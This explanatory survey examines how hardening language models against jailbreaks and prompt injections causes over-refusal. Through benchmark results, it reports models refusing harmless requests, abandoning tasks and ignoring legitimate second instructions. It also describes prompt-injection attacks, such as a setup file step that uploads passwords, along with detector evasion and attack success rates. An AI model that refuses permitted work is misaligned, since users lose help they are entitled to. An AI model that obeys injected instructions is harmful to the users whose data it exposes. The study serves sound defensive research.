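| Refusing a safe request that sounds dangerous | A user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the model declines to discuss killing. |
| Abandoning a task because the data look suspicious | An agent stops summarising emails when it reaches one telling staff to change their passwords. |
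| Ignoring a legitimate instruction | A user asks two questions in one message, and the model answers only the first. |
| Losing general ability | The model solves fewer mathematics problems than before. |

Test results often don't separate these effects. PIPETTE, for instance, measured drops in benign utility, which falls whether an agent gives up too easily or gets worse at its work.

It is also hard to tell which training made a model overcautious. Developers train models both to refuse plainly harmful requests and to withstand attacks, and either kind of training can have this effect. The best way to isolate the effect of attack training is an experiment that changes only the attack data, but much of the evidence comes from finished models that differ in many other ways.

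### Refusing safe requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten questions that are harmless but use the vocabulary of dangerous requests. There are ten types, with 25 questions of each. Some contain a figure of speech, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical event or a fictional character's private details.

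A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions. To catch such models, Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe questions, changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Because the two versions share most of their words, a model can handle both correctly only if it distinguishes their meanings.

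The table gives results from 2023. In a partial refusal, the model might write that it can't promote killing, but then suggest ways to kill time at an airport.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
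| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Llama 2's original system prompt, which Meta later dropped, accounted for many of its refusals. GPT-4 refused nearly as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 but far fewer safe ones, so a model can be cautious without refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Meta and Mistral had not published their training data, so the results don't show whether attack data or general safety training caused the remaining refusals.

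XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly, and they used a language model to build a larger test. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. For example, a request about how to kill someone might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play.

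Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. When they rejected one, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the test if the three judged the answer safe. The finished test has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. A separate set of 600 harmful requests is used to identify models that answer everything.

OR-Bench also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three strong models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of these, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and GPT-4o 6.7%. These rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the set consists of prompts that models had already refused.

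This selection probably also increases the share of prompts that really are harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. If models refused 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones, harmful prompts would make up about 14% of the refused prompts, and models would be right to refuse them.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same trade-off. Their refusals on the hard set of safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Comparing finished models can't show how much of this pattern comes from training on attacks.

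In the WildJailbreak experiments, training on jailbreaks made the model refuse most harmless prompts written in the same style, but only when the training data included no such harmless prompts. How much attack data increases over-refusal therefore depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

### Published rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers now report refusing far fewer harmless requests on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor. The difference is smaller than the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also handled 98.76% of harmful requests safely, up from 97.27% for its predecessor.

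*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refused requests were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of recent models. Opus 5 also resisted prompt injections better than its predecessor, so injection resistance can improve without a general rise in refusals. But a test that uses harmless requests doesn't measure whether an agent abandons harmless documents.

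Results for particular subjects can be worse. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

These rates aren't comparable with OR-Bench's, because OR-Bench uses prompts that several models had already refused, and Anthropic didn't select its prompts that way. They also come from models that have been through many kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of attack data.

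### How models learn surface cues

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals on XSTest to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to particular words rather than the meaning of the sentence. Training encourages this when a word reliably predicts the desired response.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary messages. The word "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks and 6 of the ordinary messages. If the model treats every message containing "ignore" as an attack, it will be correct about 99% of the time on those messages. Learning to distinguish an attacker who writes "ignore your instructions" from a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning would then improve its accuracy very little.

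In real use, attacks are much rarer than in training. Suppose 1% of a million messages are attacks, and "ignore" is as common in each kind of message as it was in training. The word would appear in 6,000 attacks and 5,940 ordinary messages, so about half of the messages the same rule flagged would be ordinary.

The cue could also be an imperative sentence in a document, an elaborate role-play or a position in the prompt. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the data used to train defences, such features can predict whether a text is an attack better than its intent does. That can't be literally true if the intent determines the label, but a surface cue may be easier to learn. Once the model has learned it, the training loss is low, so further training does little to teach the model anything subtler.

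### False alarms on harmless data

NotInject tests whether these cues trigger false alarms in detectors, which are separate classifiers that check text for injections before the main model reads it. It therefore doesn't measure how often a hardened model abandons a task. But a detector's false alarm can have much the same effect, since it may block an email that the agent's model would have handled properly.

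To build the test in *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared how common each word was in attacks and in ordinary text. They picked words that ranked much higher in the attacks, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked that they were safe.

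The table shows how often six detectors raised false alarms on these texts and on other harmless texts, and what share of attacks they caught. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector.

| Detector | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other harmless texts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
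| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard and Deepset flagged most harmless texts even without trigger words, so their NotInject scores are weak evidence that trigger words cause false alarms. ProtectAI v2 gives clearer evidence of reliance on a surface cue, because its false alarms tripled on texts with trigger words. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it also missed most attacks.

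Li and Liu also directly measured the effect of adding attack data. An early version of their detector raised false alarms on 24.8% of NotInject. They then added 435 injections, in formats such as emails and tables, to the roughly 15,000 already in the training data. The detector caught more attacks (76.0%, up from 70.2%) and raised fewer false alarms on other harmless texts. But its false alarms on NotInject rose to 35.7%, which a developer who tested only on attacks and ordinary harmless texts would have missed.

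If this mechanism is right, false alarms should fall when the trigger words stop predicting attacks. Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with 1,000 additional harmless texts built around words it had wrongly flagged. Its false alarm rate on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

Removing the trigger words from the test has a similar effect on some detectors. Li and colleagues found that it cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8% on the texts with three such words. Deepset's fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%, so trigger words don't explain most of its errors.

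Newer detectors raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none on NotInject for its own detector, LLaDA-Guard. Another detector, Granite, still makes more errors as the number of trigger words rises, wrongly flagging 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

The evidence on hardened agents themselves is less direct. Benign utility fell in PIPETTE's experiments, as it would if agents had learned to stop at anything phrased as a command, but these drops don't show how many tasks the agents abandoned for that reason.

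### Ignoring legitimate instructions

Hardening a model against injections teaches it to ignore some instructions, and it may then ignore ones it should follow. To test this, Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. They compared Llama 3 and Mistral models with versions hardened by StruQ or SecAlign. The table gives results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
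|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The hardened models refused few of the first questions in a prompt but up to 90% of the second questions. When a prompt contained five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral was less likely to answer each successive one. StruQ and SecAlign train on examples in which an added instruction is an attack, so the models may have learned to reject any instruction that comes later in a prompt.

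This is a fault if both questions appeared in the instruction section, which the two methods keep separate from untrusted data. If the second question were in the data section, the model would be right to ignore it.

Trigger words had less effect on the hardened models than position did. On harmless prompts with trigger words, the hardened models' refusal rates ranged from 2.7 percentage points below the original models' to 12.4 points above. Li and colleagues say a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both hardened models and detectors, but only two detectors in their results show increases that large.

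Comparing each hardened model with its original comes close to isolating the effect of attack data, but the hardened models also trained on ordinary examples, which could have changed their behaviour. A version trained on only the ordinary examples would have been a better control.

Training against persuasion can have a similar cost, because a model may learn to reject a user's valid correction.

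### Losing general ability

Li and colleagues also report that hardening reduced average accuracy on three reasoning tests. For Llama 3 with SecAlign, it fell from 31.6% to 22.4%. They attribute the drop to topics missing from the defence data, but the averages include the second questions that the models refused to answer, so the refusals already described account for much of it.

Accuracy on the first question is a better measure of ability. It fell by 8 to 16 points on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell for two of the four hardened models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for the other. SecAlign's developers had found no decline in the quality of answers to ordinary questions, so the measured loss depends on the test.

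Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in *Safety Tax*, a study of general safety training on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with answers. The answers in DirectRefusal all consist of the same short reasoning and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

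The next table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and on GPQA. The last column shows the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
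| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training:

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Safety training lowered the model's average accuracy on reasoning by 30.9 percentage points with DirectRefusal and by 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from.

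Neither dataset contained jailbreaks or injections, so the study measures the cost of general safety training rather than hardening. The fine-tuning data also included no ordinary problems, which might have preserved the model's reasoning ability. Repeating one short piece of reasoning in every example may have taught the model to reason less in general. These conditions probably made the loss of reasoning ability larger than it would be in a developer's usual training.

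Safety gains and reasoning losses did not always go together. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. After the same training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only about one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data reduces reasoning accuracy less when it resembles what the model would write itself.

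Later papers mostly accept that the safety tax exists and try to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter safety reasoning gives a better balance. DirectRefusal's short reasoning had the opposite result, perhaps because every example used the same text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies still leave a slight loss.

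Measuring how much hardening alone reduces helpfulness requires a θ₀ that has already been through general safety training. Experiments on latent adversarial training came close to this. In them, adding perturbations to refusal training lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 2.6 points. OpenAI claims no loss for GPT-5.6 but has published no such figures.

### When a small rise in refusals matters

Most requests are legitimate, so even a small rise in false refusals affects many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are attacks, and hardening cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 5% but raises the false refusal rate from 1% to 3%. Hardening would then prevent 1,500 successful attacks and cause 19,800 more false refusals.

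| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | −1,500 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 990,000 | 9,900 | 29,700 | +19,800 |

Hardening stops 1,500 attacks and refuses 19,800 more legitimate requests, or about 13 for every attack stopped. It does more good than harm only if:

$$\frac{h_{\text{attack}}}{h_{\text{refusal}}} > \frac{(1-q)\,\Delta f}{q\,\Delta a}$$

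h_attack is the average harm of a successful attack, and h_refusal is the average harm of a false refusal. q is the share of requests that are attacks, Δf is the rise in the false refusal rate, and Δa is the fall in the attack success rate. In the example, the right side is (0.99 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.15), or 13.2. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, the right side would be about 133.

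If each false refusal wastes one minute, the extra refusals waste 330 hours of users' time. That is a lot of time to lose to prevent 1,500 swear words, but little to prevent 1,500 emptied bank accounts. If a successful attack could help someone build a biological weapon, preventing even one attack might justify all of the refusals.

These figures are based on the assumption that every request is independent. An attacker may try again until something works, so hardening may prevent fewer than 1,500 successes. A user whose request was refused may also rephrase it and get an answer.

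A false refusal can also do far more harm than wasting a minute of the user's time. One OR-Bench question is about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, which a worried parent might need to know.

Developers can reasonably accept more false refusals on subjects where misuse would do more harm. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and accepts that they will block some harmless uses. These classifiers are separate from the model's training, but the same reasoning applies to training.

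False refusals also affect some users more than others. In the example, the average rate after hardening is 3%. If all of these refusals were concentrated in a tenth of legitimate requests, such as those about computer security, people making those requests would be refused 30% of the time, while everyone else would notice no change. Opus 4.5's refusals suggest that security engineers, chemists and people who work against human trafficking are more likely to be affected than someone asking for a recipe.

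The people a hardened model wrongly refuses may not be the people the hardening protects. When a model mistakes a chemist's question for a jailbreak, the chemist loses an answer for the sake of other people's safety. With indirect injections, an attacker might steal the user's own files, so the user has more reason to accept an agent that sometimes abandons a harmless email. The user could sensibly choose a more cautious agent for banking than for restaurant reviews.

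## Whether the cost can be avoided

Hardening has made models less helpful in many experiments, but that doesn't prove it has to. Researchers who work on image classifiers have argued over this question since 2018, and their arguments can help developers of language models work out which losses they could avoid.

### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and hard to fool. The task is like telling cats from dogs. Ear shape scores +1 for cat-like ears and −1 for dog-like ears, and is right for 95% of animals. The classifier also gets 10,000 faint texture measurements. Each has a mean of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, but a standard deviation of 1, so it points to the right animal only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000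 cancels out most of that variation, and the result is right 99.9% of the time.

Now an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.06. This barely affects an ear score of +1, but it moves a cat's average texture from +0.03 to −0.03, the usual value for a dog. A classifier that uses only textures falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, while one that uses only ears stays at 95%.

Combining the two doesn't help much. An attacked cat with cat-like ears has dog-like textures, so it looks exactly like an ordinary dog with misleading ears. The classifier must give both the same answer. Dogs and cats with misleading ears make up 5% of ordinary animals, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It can therefore be right about at most a fifth of the attacked animals that look like them, which make up 95% of attacked animals. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.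 In general:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Here p is how often the reliable feature is right, and δ is the classifier's error rate without an attack. More training data can't raise this limit.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The weak features improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.
2. The reliable feature is sometimes wrong.
3. The attacker can reverse the weak features without changing the reliable one or the right answer.
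4. An attacked member of one class can look exactly like an ordinary member of the other.

*Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* supports the first and third premises for real images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found that features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted are widespread in standard datasets.

### The reply that training is at fault

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reject the fourth premise for real pictures. In four datasets, they measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one of a different class. In one dataset of small colour photographs, every test picture differed from every training picture of another class by at least 0.22 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard experiments may change each pixel by at most 0.031. In two of the datasets, the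 separation held only after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

If classes are that far apart, a perfect classifier exists, which assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. An attacked cat is still within 0.031 of a real cat and at least 0.18 from any dog, so the attack never changes the answer. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, so no such classifier exists.

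Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on how networks are trained. On the colour photographs, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training pictures but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary network. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training data. On pictures of house numbers, adding dropout to one training method raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On the colour photographs, the same method with dropout reached only 86.4% accuracy, so most of the loss remained.

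The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different data. But the reply proves only that a good classifier exists, and building the one in the proof would require every possible picture of a cat. Finding a robust classifier may also take more data than finding an ordinary one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a lower bound on the data needed for robust linear classifiers, even when the classes are well separated.

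### What carries over to language

The premise about weak features carries over well to language models. Words such as "ignore" help to predict attacks, but an attacker can leave them out without weakening the attack. The limit on the size of the attack doesn't carry over, because an attacker can rewrite the whole text. This makes attacks stronger, but a big enough rewrite can also change the right answer. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions may become a history question that the model should answer.

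Separation also holds for some requests to language models. For example, XSTest's questions about killing a Python process and killing a person are close in wording but far apart in meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) checks whether rewording a request without changing its meaning makes a model switch from answering to refusing. Stability under rewording is similar to the smoothness that Yang and colleagues want from a classifier.

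There is also evidence from language models that the training method causes much of the loss. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B in several ways on the same data. Each test item hides a harmless question in a passage. The model should ignore the question there but answer it when the user asks it directly.

| Training | Hidden questions ignored | Answered when the user asks |
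|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% |
| SecAlign's preference loss | 95.4% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with text marking the passage | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Fixed changes to the passage's activations | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% |

The first column counts only questions that the model answers when the user asks them. An overlay is a set of small trained adapters that change the model's activations only at the tokens of the untrusted passage. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it handles the user's text as usual. Fine-tuning changed how the model handled all text, and as a result the model followed fewer legitimate instructions.

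The test resembles the training data, and the overlay is Penman's own method. Attackers who adapt to the overlay succeed more often. A gradient-based search with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items. That rate fell to 14% after the overlay was itself adversarially trained.

### Requests that no training can settle

Sometimes the classes overlap. Suppose a user tells an agent to follow the steps in a setup file, and one of the ten steps uploads the user's saved passwords. Obeying every step would give away the passwords, but the agent can't install anything if it ignores the whole file. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) treats any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, which is the wrong rule for this user. An instruction hierarchy doesn't solve the problem either, because the user told the agent to follow the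 file.

Attackers benefit when a user's request lets outside material determine what the agent does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to such material. When the user named no action, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list, prewritten injections succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of tasks where the user was more specific. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) likewise found that agents treat a project's README file as trusted guidance, so a harmful step in it looks like part of the task.

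A capable agent can refuse to upload passwords, since installing a program rarely requires that. But an honest developer and an attacker could write the same instruction to open a port in the firewall.

The same problem arises when a security researcher and a criminal send identical questions about a software flaw. If the model answers 70% of the time, it helps 70% of the researchers and 70% of the criminals. When the requests are identical, no amount of training on the text can make the model help legitimate users more often than attackers.

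This also limits how much loss is unavoidable. If 2% of legitimate requests are identical to attacks, an ideal model could stop every attack while refusing only that 2%. Any further refusals of legitimate requests come from flaws in the training.

### How to read a plot of resistance and usefulness

Remedies can be compared on a plot with attack success rate (ASR) on the horizontal axis and benign utility on the vertical axis. Each model is one point, and the best corner is the top left. A remedy that moves the point up and to the left improves both measures. If it moves the point down and to the left, the model has become more resistant but less useful, and the points before and after aren't enough to judge the remedy.

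The developer then needs to plot the old method's utility against its ASR by running it at several settings, such as different amounts of attack data. Suppose the old method gives 90% utility at 20% ASR, 80% at 10%, and 65% at 5%. A new method with 65% utility at 5% ASR is no improvement, because adjusting the old method gives the same result. The new method would be better if it had 75% utility at 5% ASR, even though the old method reaches 90% utility at 20% ASR.

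Defences can also be tested against a simple minimum baseline, an agent that abandons tasks at random. Abandoning half its tasks halves both its utility and its ASR. Varying the fraction abandoned can therefore reach any point on the straight line from the original model to the bottom left corner, and a defence below that line has lower utility than random abandonment would at the same ASR.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures. Each of its 60 tasks requires an agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside material, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The table shows some of the defences tested on GPT-4o. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, DRIFT restricts the agent to a revisable plan, and the other three are detectors.

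| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

An agent that abandoned tasks at random until its utility fell to 30% would still have an ASR of about 21%. DRIFT does far better than that, but it sacrifices a lot of utility. ProtectAI does worse than an agent that always stops. PromptGuard2 appears to improve both benign utility and ASR, but it discards everything a tool returns when it detects an injection, which cut utility under attack by more than half. A second plot showing utility under attack would reveal this loss. Spotlighting's gain in benign utility is one task out of 60.

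The only hardened model in the study, Meta SecAlign 70B, had 55.0% benign utility and a 9.0% attack success rate. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, completed 10% of the tasks. This baseline is too low to credit the hardening with the gain, but SecAlign's result shows that a model trained to ignore injected instructions can still follow some helpful ones.

All these figures come from one prewritten attack. A stronger attacker would succeed more often, moving the points to the right, as the search by Nasr and colleagues did for Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo.

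A single score that combines safety and over-refusal can make it unclear which of the two has changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) averages a safety score and an over-refusal score. A model that fails 10% of the time on each gets the same average as one that fails 0% of the time on one and 20% on the other.

Many finished models probably fall well short of the best achievable tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

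### Changing the mix of training data

In the WildJailbreak experiments, harmless lookalikes reduced both over-refusal and the success of outside jailbreaks, so they improved both sides.

Changing the proportions of the training data often only trades fewer successful attacks for more over-refusal, or the reverse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added more refusals to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, past-tense attacks stopped working but over-refusal rose. Adding still more refusals only increased over-refusal further, since the attacks were already failing.

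Retain data trains the model to keep its old behaviour. In Penman's clean examples, the target is whatever the frozen model would have written. Other examples train the model to copy untrusted text exactly, including random strings, and the finished model copied all 500 test passages without an error. But the fine-tuned models in the comparison were trained on the same clean examples and still lost utility, so retain data doesn't make up for a poor method.

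*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety training that aims to spread refusal behaviour more widely across a model. Over-refusal stayed the same or fell slightly on every model tested except Gemma-2-2B, where it rose slightly.

### Safe completion in place of refusal

The cats-and-dogs argument allows only two answers, but a language model can give part of one. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used this in training GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

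$$r = h \times s$$

Here h is the reply's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Like the task-completion reward of He and colleagues, the product gives no credit for doing well on one side alone. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal keyless cars. With invented scores:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
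| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An overview of known methods, with ways to protect a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The model still can't tell a car owner from a thief, but it no longer needs to, because the overview covers most of what the owner needs and is of little use to a thief.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. Among safe replies, those from the safe-completion model were slightly more helpful for harmless and unclear requests. For malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, but a plain refusal gets the lowest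 mark on that scale, so some of the gain comes from declining more politely.

OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to permit high-level answers it used to forbid, which could favour the safe-completion model when a grader applies the policy. The human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers never saw the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

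On these prompts, safe completion improved helpfulness without clearly reducing safety. The one exception was a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were less severe. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, not from attackers who adapt to the model. The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could combine several permitted overviews into something more dangerous.

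For the setup file, the equivalent would be to carry out the nine safe steps and report the tenth.

### Steering and calibrating refusals after training

Developers can also adjust refusals in a trained model. One way is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. Adding the same vector for every input mostly trades one kind of error for another. For example, when Lee steered a model to stop abandoning right answers, it also stopped correcting wrong ones.

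Steering can do better when it uses information that isn't in the text. In Penman's comparison, even fixed changes kept nearly all the model's utility, because the software applied them only to passages known to be untrusted. Attacks from Tensor Trust succeeded 6.4% of the time against the full overlay, compared with 13.1% against the fixed changes. But the overlay also made the model about four percentage points less likely to accept a genuine access code.

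*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse alone and steers only the form of the reply, towards explanations and alternatives.

Calibration means matching a model's estimates to real frequencies, so that of the requests it rates as 10% likely to be attacks, about 10% are. With good estimates, a developer can refuse whenever:

$$P(\text{attack}) > \frac{h_{\text{refusal}}}{h_{\text{attack}} + h_{\text{refusal}}}$$

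The two h terms are the harms of a false refusal and of a successful attack. If a successful attack does 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, the model should refuse when the estimated probability of an attack is above 1%. Moving this threshold, or rescaling the estimates without changing their order, keeps the model on the same curve of false refusals against successful attacks, but helps the developer choose the right point on it for each subject.

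### Asking the user before a risky action

If an agent can't tell from the text whether the user wants a port opened, it can ask the user. This works against indirect injections because the user is the victim, but not against jailbreaks, where a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval requests on AgentDojo with simulated users. Agents using its designs that tie each approval to an exact action completed all 97 ordinary tasks and asked an average of 0.75 questions per task. The paper also modelled user fatigue by assuming that each question makes the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the agent never asked, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. That ranking changes with the assumptions about fatigue, so the small gap between the last two means little.

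Real users seem to tire of reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. Actions had gone through automatically in 80 cases, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the action would do. A plot of attack success rate against utility doesn't include the burden of review, so a fair comparison also has to report how many questions the agent asks per task.

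Asking the user can also create new weaknesses. *ASPI* (2026) found that ten leading models became substantially more vulnerable to prompt injections while they were seeking clarification. Approving one step at a time can also miss the overall effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user forbade.

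Choosing when to ask may help more than asking more often. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about both the type of action and whether they could undo it. An agent could therefore create a file without asking, but ask before steps such as deleting a backup or sending money.
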